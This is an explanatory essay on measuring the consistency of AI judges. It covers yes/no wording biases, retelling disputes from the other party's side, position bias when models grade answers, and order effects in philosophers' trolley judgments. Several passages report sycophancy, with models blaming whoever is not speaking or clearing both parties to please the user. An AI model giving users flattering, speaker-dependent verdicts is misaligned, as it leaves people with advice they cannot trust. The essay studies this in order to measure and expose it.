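Luna says yes only 46% of the time, despite its strong tendency to affirm. It may also have a bias toward the word "no" that cancels out this tendency, though the two would have to be about equally strong. Another possibility is that the tendency to affirm appears only when a model has to translate its answer into a letter or symbol.

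A further experiment suggests that the attachment isn't a general trait of Luna. Huang repeated the tests on three configurations, this time reversing the whole question, as in the leave/stay example, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, no longer clearly different from zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared. Sonnet 4.5's overall bias went from −0.91 to −0.96, so this newer model showed an extreme form of the habit that Cheung and colleagues had found in older ones.

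The ordinary test correctly ranks the two models by how far a user can rely on their yes/no answers, but it gets the order wrong on whose verdict depends on the wording, at least when the wordings are "approve" and "oppose". Sonnet 4.5 said no to nearly everything, so a user could learn almost nothing from its "no". Using letters did not fix this completely, because Sonnet then leaned towards B by about 0.40. The Sonnet figures are also less certain than Luna's because they come from only 43% of the planned sets of yes/no questions (the other sets were missing at least one readable answer), and the figures for letters cover only 11 dilemmas.

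All the other configurations had at least one measurable bias of this kind, and 20 of the 23 still did after correcting for the number of comparisons and ignoring biases below 0.05. Newer models were not reliably less biased. Claude Opus 5 was biased towards particular words, positions and letters without reasoning, but all its biases were small at the maximum level of reasoning.

Reasoning often reduced the biases that came from words and positions, and it brought Sonnet 4.5's overall bias 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's overall bias barely changed as reasoning increased (−0.08, −0.07, −0.09), but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22, an improvement that a tester looking only at overall bias would have missed. It also helps to check that a model did reason, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 set to low effort used no reasoning in 96.5% of calls.

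### How firm opinions hide susceptibility

A model can pass a reversal test because wording doesn't affect it or because the dilemmas were too easy for wording to matter. If a model is certain that the landlord was wrong, even a fairly strong pull towards "yes" won't change its answer. This follows from the equations above, because neither probability can go above 1 or below 0. If a model's stance is close to −1 or 1, any visible pull must be very small.

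Huang represents this with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the strength of a view into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Here θ is the model's view of a case, measured separately with ratings and running from −1 to 1. The form of the question shifts this view by m in one direction or the other. The number s describes how gradually the model switches between answers as its view changes, so a small s means it switches abruptly.

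For a model with m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the two probabilities in a clear case with θ = 0.8 are σ(10) and σ(6). Both are above 0.997, so the verdict almost never flips. In a close case with θ = 0.1, they are σ(3) ≈ 0.95 and σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, so the model usually gives opposite verdicts to the two versions, although its susceptibility is the same. In general, the more likely verdict changes only when θ is between −m and m.

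A low flip rate therefore means little without knowing roughly how close the cases were for that model. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had almost no overall bias, and 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close for it, so the wording had many chances to change its answers. Its estimated m was −0.03, though the data are compatible with anything from −0.12 to 0.09. Gemini 3 Flash also had almost no overall bias, but only three dilemmas were close for it. The curve fitted to its answers suggests a substantial pull towards "no" and a smaller one towards the first option, but its views were firm enough to keep both from showing in the overall bias. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switched so abruptly between answers (s = 0.03) that the data provide little information about its susceptibility.

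The curve is a simplification because it assumes that the form shifts every case by the same amount. Huang tested it by using the earlier fit and new ratings to predict how Claude Haiku 4.5 would answer ten new dilemmas. The average pull of the word was −0.49, against a prediction of −0.44, and the average pull of position was −0.32, against −0.37. But predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and for position the old average would have been a better guess. The curve helps explain why flips cluster around close cases, but it doesn't reliably predict which dilemmas will flip.

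### Asking without yes or no

If the format causes much of the trouble, a tester should be able to recover a model's view by asking in another way. Huang did this by having the model rate how acceptable each course of action was in 24 versions of the question, which varied the wording, the length of the scale and whether high numbers meant acceptable or unacceptable. The average rating of one course minus that of the other gives θ. The typical spread between versions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, on a scale from −1 to 1. The yes/no biases reached 0.91. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the ratings seem to be much less sensitive to form.

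The models also stated their decisions in their own words, without a list of options. Two other AI models read each answer and recorded which course it chose, if any. Of the 23,035 answers, which came from 21 of the configurations, both found a clear decision in 22,471 (97.5%) and agreed on the course chosen in all of these. A model that answers no to both "approve" and "oppose" can therefore usually say what it would do.

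These decisions agreed fairly well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87 across configurations) and equally well with the stance z from the yes/no questions. The yes/no answers therefore contained much of the same information once both versions were combined to cancel the pull. A correlation of 0.87 mostly shows that a model leans more strongly towards breaking the rule in the same dilemmas under each method. The verdicts can still differ in close cases.

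A stable view can also be an uncommon one. On a dilemma about Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash rated sacrificing someone for the greater good at +0.99, while the other models averaged around −0.67. Gemini gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, and it also chose the sacrifice in its own words, so it had not misunderstood the scale. Its consistency across formats doesn't show whether Gemini or the other models were right.

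### What a flip says about the judge

When a model flips between "approve" and "oppose" in one-word answers, the safest conclusion is that a single answer in that format doesn't reveal its view of the case, though it may still have a stable one. Before counting the flip against the model's judgment, a tester should put both versions of the question to it several times, to allow for noise, and ask for a decision in free text. If the decision is the same every time, the problem is mainly in how the model turns its view into a "yes" or "no".

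If the decision still changes, the wording is affecting the model's conclusion. A flip in a clear case is a serious error. In a close case, a small irrelevant influence is enough to change the decision, so a model that flips may judge most other cases well. But the flip is a fault even then, because whether the question says "approve" or "oppose" should not affect the decision.

The yes/no format does little to excuse inconsistent answers when the yes or no is all that anyone will see. A tenant who asks whether to oppose the landlord's decision and gets a one-word "no" has received bad advice if the model would have sided with the tenant in a full paragraph. The same problem arises when software acts only on a model's yes/no verdict. In those uses, the model and its answer format should be evaluated together, and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning would be a very bad judge, regardless of what it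 could have said in its own words.

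## Telling the same dispute from the other side

A perspective swap retells a dispute from another party's point of view, such as when the landlord describes the deposit dispute after the tenant has. Whether it was fair to keep the money depends on the facts, not on who describes them, so the AI should blame the same person in both versions.

A judge has to change the label on the verdict to blame the same person in both tellings of a dispute. If the landlord was in the wrong, the right answer is "the other party is at fault" when the tenant tells the story and "the narrator is at fault" when the landlord does. Giving the same label both times would blame the tenant in one telling and the landlord in the other.

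| Verdict when the tenant tells it | Verdict when the landlord tells it | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Other party at fault | Narrator at fault | The landlord, both times |
| Narrator at fault | Other party at fault | The tenant, both times |
| Other party at fault | Other party at fault | Whoever isn't speaking |
| Narrator at fault | Narrator at fault | Whoever is speaking |

"Everyone is at fault" and "no one is at fault" mean the same thing whoever is speaking, so these labels should not change when the narrator does. If a tester offers only "at fault" and "not at fault", a judge who thinks nobody did anything wrong will choose "not at fault" for both narrators without being inconsistent. The labels "approve" and "oppose" have the same problem.

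A tester can also ask what share of the blame the narrator deserves. Let n₁ be the narrator's share when the tenant tells the story and n₂ the share when the landlord does. For a consistent judge they add up to 1. If the judge thinks the tenant deserves a share t but takes d off whoever is speaking, then n₁ = t − d and n₂ = 1 − t − d, so

$$t = \frac{1 + n_1 - n_2}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{1 - n_1 - n_2}{2}.$$

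With n₁ = 0.2 and n₂ = 0.4, the judge's underlying view is that the tenant deserves 40% of the blame, and the judge assigns each narrator 20 percentage points less blame than that view implies.

A model can reasonably talk to the two parties differently. For example, it might comfort one and urge the other to apologise. But someone who asks who was in the wrong wants an impartial judgment, not an argument for their side. Retelling the dispute from the other side resembles role reversal, in which people ask whether they would accept a verdict in the other party's place, though the philosopher R. M. Hare recognised that a fanatic could pass that test.

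### Changing the voice but not the side

Retelling the tenant's story in the third person is a different kind of edit, because it is still the tenant's story and both the blame and the label should stay the same. The point-of-view edits in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study are of this kind. Their disputes came from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four other models then judged the disputes by blaming the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or by asking for more information.

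| Verdicts flipped | Surface edits | Point-of-view edits | Persuasion cues | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The point-of-view edits clearly changed some verdicts, but the change of voice may not have been the main cause. One edit put the story in the third person and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other put it in the first person and flipped 21.3%, although the original posts were already in the first person. That edit removed the references to Reddit and replaced "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?", and the models chose from new labels, such as "at fault" in place of "you're the asshole". These aren't quite the same question, because someone can be at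 fault over a small thing without being an asshole. The third-person version also changed the labels and removed the Reddit language. Since its flip rate was only 6 points higher, the new wording and labels probably had more effect than the change of voice.

Two people audited 100 of the rewritten posts. Both found that every post preserved the core conflict, and both passed 94 of them overall. But one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, with only one post in common, so at least one reviewer saw an unintended change in 26 of the 100. Most of these changes were probably minor, such as a shift in tone, but even that can matter in a close case.

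Most of the flips were in close cases. When a model had first blamed only the other party, the verdict changed 8.9% of the time. When it had first said "no one is at fault", the verdict changed far more often, though van Nuenen and Sachdeva give the rate as 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in another. They also asked each model about 200 of the disputes 15 times each. Where a model nearly always gave the same verdict, the predicted chance of a flip was 15–25%, compared with 35–55% where its answers varied a lot. This fits the logistic curve that Huang used for yes/no questions. Still, 58% of the flips were more than fine adjustments, because they changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

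The answer protocol, meaning how the tester asks for the verdict, also had a large effect. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, which a model receives before the user's message, changed 22.5%. Giving the model only the post, with no instructions or labels, changed 55.0%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that protocol matters more than content, but their comparison is unfair. Half the posts they chose for the protocol test were ones where GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts are the easiest to flip. GPT-4.1-mini also had to assign the labels for the free-form replies. In a check of 59 replies, it agreed with the two human readers only 48% and 56% of the time, while they agreed with each other 68% of the time.

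Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator. Models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of verdicts under the standard instructions, but in only 9.2% when they received just the story. Most people who take a dispute to a chatbot probably write something closer to the story alone.

The models didn't simply believe whatever the narrator said. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. At first, three of the four models blamed no one. When an edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. Across all the posts, self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Adding that other people thought the narrator was wrong raised it by 4.3 points, but that is arguably new evidence,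 so a judge may reasonably respond to it.

### Clearing both parties

To find out whether a model sides with whoever is speaking, a tester has to present the dispute from the other party's side too. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this as part of *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users or flatter them too much. They started with 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, all of which the community had judged in the poster's favor. GPT-4o picked out those where the other person was clearly in the wrong and rewrote each one from that person's point of view, which left 1,591 pairs. The models had to answer only "YTA" ("you're the asshole") or "NTA" ("not the asshole"). The score is the share of pairs in which a model answered NTA to both versions.

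In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother, but GPT-4o cleared them both.

Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models between March and September 2025. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of pairs. The four commercial models averaged 23%, while the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 62%.

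Two studies from November 2026 used these pairs on newer models. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with different system prompts. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared the same models on the chat website and through the API, the interface developers use. They tested 1,000 of the pairs on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

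| Model | Cleared both parties | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | Cheng and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | Cheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 22% | Cheng and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 40% | Cheng and colleagues |
| Seven open-weight models | 49–68% | Cheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no special prompt | 25% | Naveed and Fain |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chat website | 43% | Klem and Peters |
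| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, API | 82% | Klem and Peters |

Newer models are therefore not reliably better. DeepSeek's result shows that the same model can score very differently depending on how people access it. On the benchmark's other measures, such as softening criticism, Klem and Peters generally found more sycophancy on the chat websites than through the APIs, so testers can't assume that API results show the worst case.

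A low score doesn't guarantee consistency, because the score excludes pairs in which the model blames both narrators. A model that always said YTA would score 0%, and one that tossed a coin would clear both narrators in 25% of pairs and blame both in another 25%. A tester should report both rates. A high score can come from siding with the narrator or from a preference for the label "NTA", like the preferences for "no" in the previous section. Asking "Is the other person the asshole?" would separate the two explanations, since a model that sides with the narrator should then say yes.

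Cheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to change "Am I the asshole?" to "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" in the rewritten stories. If a rewritten post ends that way, a judge who thinks the original poster did nothing wrong should say "not the asshole" both times, and the benchmark will count this correct answer as sycophancy. The rewritten posts quoted in the paper ask "Am I in the wrong?" instead, so it isn't clear how many pairs are affected.

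*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Keeping only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, cleared both parties in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3.

### When a one-sided story is evidence

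Those lost details raise a serious objection. If the landlord doesn't mention that the carpet was worn out, a judge who hears only the landlord's account may be right, given those facts, to blame the tenant. People often leave things out when they describe their own quarrels, so perhaps a sensible judge should sometimes side with whoever is telling the story.

The objection has some force even when both stories contain the same facts, because the fact that someone is asking can be evidence. Suppose that one party is in the wrong and each is equally likely to be the one. Suppose also that people ask a chatbot about a dispute 60% of the time when the other party wronged them, and 30% of the time when they were in the wrong themselves. Then the probability that someone who asks is the wronged party is

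$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

This holds whether the tenant or the landlord asks. The conclusions in the two cases don't contradict each other, because they rest on different evidence. A judge who knew that both had asked would return to a probability of one half.

But who is asking is only weak evidence. Suppose the facts favour the landlord by odds of 10 to 1. Learning that the tenant is asking halves the odds to 5 to 1, which still favours the landlord. Who is asking should decide only close cases, and Cheng and colleagues chose disputes in which someone was clearly in the wrong. The 60% and 30% are also invented. People who have behaved badly may be just as keen to hear that they did nothing wrong, in which case asking is no evidence of who is right.

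A flattering story is similarly poor evidence, because people tell flattering stories whether or not they were in the right. A judge who hears only one side should allow for this instead of simply believing the speaker. The judge can ask what the landlord would say about the carpet, or tell the tenant that the verdict holds only if nothing important is missing.

The cleanest way to avoid the objection is to keep the facts the same. The tester writes one neutral account of the deposit dispute, says that both parties accept it, and changes only the last line, which reads "I am the tenant" or "I am the landlord". The prompt can add that a coin toss decided which of them would ask. Who is asking is then no evidence of who was in the wrong, so if the blame shifts with the asker, the model is favouring its user. A third version, in which the asker has no part in the dispute, would show which of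 the two verdicts had shifted.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) comes fairly close to testing a dispute from both sides. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the same actions twice, once in an independent evaluation and once in a direct reply to the user, and their judgments differed systematically. The other party never asks for a judgment, so this isn't a full swap of sides. But a missing detail can't explain the difference, because the actions were the same both times.

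Another approach is to keep the same pairs and change the prompt or the way the model is accessed. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini cleared both parties in 63% of pairs when the prompt told it to put agreement and validation first, and in 19% when the prompt put accuracy first. The stories were identical, so details missing from them can't explain this 44-point gap, or the 39-point gap between DeepSeek's two access modes. However, the accuracy prompt lowered GPT-5.4-mini's ordinary rate by only about 5 points. The remaining 19% could be a habit that a prompt doesn't remove or a fair response to one-sided stories.

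An experiment in *ELEPHANT* partly supports the objection. If models clear both parties out of sycophancy toward the user, they should do so less often when both stories are told in the third person, because the user is no longer in the dispute. The rate barely changed, going from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o, from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B, and from 67% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B. In these models, much of the effect seems to come from how each story presents events, or from a preference for "NTA", rather than from sycophancy. Either would still be a fault if the facts in both stories were the same. But in a benchmark where half the rewritten stories lost important details, the rate of clearing both parties probably overestimates how often models side with someone merely for being the narrator.

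### Political requests from both sides

Political tests use paired prompts too. In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a test that gives a model the same political topic from opposing viewpoints. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens healthcare. A model is even-handed if it puts equal detail and effort into both replies, so it would fail if it wrote three good paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

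Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. These predate models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Because the grader was itself a Claude model, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's score therefore depends partly on whether politely avoiding a request counts as unequal treatment, and I don't think that should be left to the grader.

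This test measures something different from a perspective swap. The users want an essay rather than a verdict, so a model should help both of them. A model eager to please every user would write two equally enthusiastic essays and score very well, but in a perspective swap it would clear both the tenant and the landlord. A test of the model's verdicts would have a left-leaning user and a right-leaning user both ask whether the law has improved healthcare, and would require the model to give them the same answer.

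Equal effort is also different from accuracy. If one claim has much better evidence, two honest essays may not be equally persuasive. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

### What each user sees

Suppose a model always sides with the narrator. The tenant asks about the deposit and is told that the landlord was in the wrong. The verdict stays the same when the tenant asks again the next day, rewords the question and swaps the order of the options, so the noise floor and the flip rate are both zero. The landlord could run the same checks and find the opposite verdict just as stable. The inconsistency appears only when the two conversations are compared, and neither party sees the other's. Training the model to give steadier answers to one narrator would not remove it.

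Cheng and colleagues point out that it is hard to judge from a single query whether a model is affirming the user too much, especially because people tend to favour whatever confirms their own view. A cautiously worded reply can still be one-sided. *What Did They Mean?*, a 2026 study of ambiguous social situations, found that 63 of 72 replies from Claude, GPT and Gemini models used words such as "maybe" but still built the answer around a single favoured interpretation. Warmth is not a reliable sign of bias either, since a model can tell the landlord that it is annoying to find a stained carpet and still say that keeping the whole deposit was unfair. *FIGS* (2026) criticises the single-reply scores in *ELEPHANT* for counting such warmth as sycophancy, and notes that the paired test more directly targets siding with the user.

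User ratings may reward the habit of clearing both parties. Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the model with no special prompt. That version also cleared both parties least often.

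The tenant can still run a rough version of the test by opening a new conversation and telling the story as the landlord, keeping every fact from the first version. If the model now blames the tenant, its first verdict depended on who was telling the story. If it blames the landlord again, that is mildly reassuring, but the tenant wrote both versions and may not know what the landlord would have added.

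## Changing the order of options, answers and cases

A tester can change the order of the options a judge chooses from, the two texts it compares, or the cases in a series. This takes almost no work and keeps the wording the same, whereas retelling a dispute from the other side takes careful rewriting and can lose details. The order of the options or texts should never affect the verdict, but the order of the cases sometimes should, because a judge can learn from one case how to judge the next.

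### Options and rubrics

Listing "the landlord was right" as option A or option B doesn't change the facts about the carpet. A judge might have some reason to consider the order, since people sometimes arrange options on purpose, as when a doctor names the recommended treatment first. That reason no longer applies if the tester shuffles the options and tells the judge. Many of the models in Huang's yes/no tests leaned towards one position anyway.

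Order can also affect how a model grades answers against a written rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings made with the rubric in one fixed order and rankings balanced across several orders. The top-ranked answer differed for 15–41% of prompts. For GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least bias on average, the figure was still 21–38%. A judge with low average bias can still change many top rankings, because opposite biases on different answers cancel out in the average.

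### Comparing two answers

Developers often have one AI model grade the work of others. The grading model reads a question and two answers and picks the better one, and its choices can decide which model ranks higher or what a new model learns in training. Grading models can show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) traces the discovery of this bias to two groups whose work first appeared in 2023. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues documented it while building MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and Peiyi Wang and colleagues showed that the order of the answers could change which model ranked higher.

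Three years later, the effect is still large, at least in small and mid-sized models. Shaik and colleagues had four small open models compare pairs of answers from two benchmarks, with each pair shown in both orders.

| Judge | Flipped on JudgeBench (534 pairs) | Flipped on MT-Bench (1,802 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 19% |

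Noise doesn't explain these flips, because the researchers had turned off random sampling and no verdict changed when they repeated 100 of the pairs in the same order. Swapping the answers in those pairs changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for the older Llama 3 8B.

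A judge who tossed a coin to pick a winner would flip on half of all pairs, and one who always picked the answer shown first would flip on every pair. The flip rate alone therefore can't separate a judge with no opinion from one with a strong preference for one position. The tester also has to count how often the judge picked the answer shown first both times and how often it picked the one shown second both times. These two counts would be about equal for a judge who tossed a coin.

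Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, counted how often four judges changed their pick when the order was swapped. They had models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian, then had the judges compare the summaries in pairs. When the judges had to pick a winner, they flipped on between 24% of pairs (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1), depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek picked the first summary in both orders about 52 times as often as it picked the second in both orders. When the article came after the summaries, it picked the second in both orders 3.6 times as often as the first.

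The summary printed next to the article had the advantage in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which leaned towards the second summary in both layouts. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, GPT-4o-mini again favoured the second text, picking it in both orders 273 times and the first in both orders 27 times. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Judges also differ a lot on the same material. In *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second text both times in 794 comparisons and the first both times in one, while for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the counts were 68 and 38. A correction worked out for one judge and one prompt may therefore make results worse with another.

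Position should matter most when the two answers are about equally good, for the same reason that a small pull towards "no" changes only close cases. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports this pattern. Zarei and colleagues found almost no difference in similarity of meaning between the pairs on which a judge flipped and the pairs on which it held steady. The averages were 0.876 and 0.868, on a measure that runs up to 1. This is weak evidence against the pattern, because all their summaries were close to being paraphrases of each other, which left little variation to measure. Similarity is also a poor guide to quality, since one wrong number can spoil a summary that otherwise matches its rival. Zarei and colleagues think that the judges fall back on position when they can't see a difference in quality, and their results fit that explanation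 but don't prove it.

### Asking in both orders

The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting the verdict if it is the same both times and recording a tie if it isn't. If the judge gives a score as well as a choice, the tester can instead average the preference over both orders. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) splits the score much as Huang split yes/no answers into a stance and a pull. A positive score favours whichever answer comes first. If q is the judge's preference for answer X over answer Y and b is its pull towards the first position, the score is q + b when X comes first and −q + b when Y does. Half the difference between the two scores is q, because b cancels.

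Suppose the tenant's question about the deposit gets a short, correct reply X and a long reply Y that misstates the terms of the lease. The judge gives too much weight to length, so q = −0.5, and it has a bias of b = 1 towards whichever reply comes first.

| | Score | Judge prefers |
|---|---|---|
| X printed first | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | X |
| Y printed first | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | Y |
| Average of both orders | (0.5 − 1.5)/2 = −0.5 | Y |

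A tester who used a single random order would get the right answer half the time. Averaging removes the flip but makes the judge always wrong. If the judge had slightly preferred the correct reply (q = 0.5), averaging would have made it always right. Averaging reveals the judge's underlying comparison without improving it. Recording a tie doesn't improve it either, because the correct reply then gets no more credit than the mistaken one.

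A judge could plausibly give too much weight to length. When Zarei and colleagues let the summaries vary freely in length, the longer one won about 74% of the decided comparisons. Some longer summaries may have deserved to win, but the share fell to 57% once every summary had to stay close to a tenth of its article's length. Swapping the order can't detect a preference for length, because the longer text is longer in either position.

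JudgeBench includes reference answers, so Shaik and colleagues could also check how often stable verdicts were right. When a judge picked the same answer in both orders, it matched the reference on 60–69% of pairs, depending on the judge. The other 31–40% are consistent errors, which asking in both orders does not remove. On pairs that flipped, the judge's verdict in the original order was right 47–51% of the time. Averaged over both orders, accuracy on these pairs must be exactly 50%, because the judge picks each answer once. Recording a tie therefore loses no accuracy on average, and it shows the user that this judge has no usable verdict on the pair.

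Asking in both orders is still worth doing, since it stops a model from climbing a leaderboard just because its answers came first. But it doubles the number of judgments, so Shaik and colleagues tried to predict which verdicts would flip without asking for a second one. They trained a simple classifier on a judge's internal activity just before its first verdict. Given one pair of answers whose verdict would flip when the order was swapped and one whose verdict wouldn't, the classifier rated the first as riskier 62–85% of the time on JudgeBench, compared with 50% for guessing.

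Zarei and colleagues tried to reduce the flips by letting the judges answer "equal" and having them reflect on each criterion separately. Together these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%. But "equal" in both orders counts as agreement on this measure, so a judge that called every pair equal would get a perfect score.

### Trolleys in two orders

Changing the order of a series of cases raises a harder problem, and the best-known experiments on it used people. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside academia. One pair was a version of the runaway trolley problem. In Switch, someone can divert a boxcar from five people towards one. In Push, someone can stop it by shoving a heavy man into its path. Among the philosophers, 54% rated the two acts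 the same when Switch came first, compared with 73% when Push came first. Among people outside academia, the figures were 53% and 68%.

Order mainly changes judgments of Switch. After condemning pushing the man, people tend to rate flipping the switch lower too, but approving of flipping the switch first doesn't lead them to approve of pushing. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argue in *Order effects in moral judgment* that, in general, order affects only judgments of normally acceptable acts that come right after unacceptable ones.

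At the end, the participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The doctrine would justify treating Push as worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 46% after seeing Push first. When the order of a second pair of dilemmas, about moral luck, favoured the same answer, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. Among people with a philosophy PhD who specialised in ethics or claimed competence in it, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophers are more skilled at finding principles to justify their verdicts than at applying principles consistently.

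*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether specialists, or philosophers who took their time, would do better. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone rated Switch and one other case, either Push or Drop, in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

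| Rated both cases the same | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all participants | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, all participants | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, all other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

Philosophers showed about the same order effect as the other academics. Ethics specialists showed a larger shift, which could be chance because there were only 99 of them in this comparison, but the result gives no sign that specialising helps. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem were no less affected by order than the rest. People asked to reflect took roughly twice as long and were more likely to tell the two cases apart, so they seem to have followed the instructions, but reflection did not reduce the order effect. The effect was also large enough to matter.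 On a scale where 4 means "neither good nor bad" and higher is worse, the average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second.

The same participants answered versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described deaths and 32% when they described lives saved, so expertise didn't prevent this framing effect either.

### Learning from an earlier case

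Some of these people may have learned something from the first case. Suppose a judge first hears about a landlord who charged a tenant for a carpet that was already 15 years old. The judge may then think to ask how old the carpet was in the case of the $1,200 deposit, and reach a better verdict. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, call this an updating effect. They reserve "genuine ordering effect" for a difference that remains once the judge has seen everything. After a judge has heard both carpet cases, their order should usually make no difference to the judge's view of either one.

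Participants rated each trolley case before they saw the next one, so the ratings could reflect updating. The question about double effect came after all the cases, so it gave the best evidence of an ordering effect rather than updating. But that result did not replicate in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. The evidence that philosophers' principles are unstable is therefore much weaker than the evidence that their ratings of cases are.

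Learning is still an unlikely explanation for the philosophers' ratings, because specialists who have discussed Push for years probably have little to learn from reading it again. In the 2015 experiment, 77% of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem and double effect, and their ratings shifted at least as much as the others' did.

That familiarity makes the order effect puzzling. In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini points out that people who have taught these cases should remember their usual answer, which the order couldn't affect. Rini suspects that those who shifted had no settled opinion, and notes that they were a minority, 42% of philosophers in the 2012 result on double effect. But that figure is the difference between 70% and 28%, and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out, so the true share could be higher. The 2015 results also suggest that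 philosophers can't easily tell whether their own opinions are settled.

### Order and expertise

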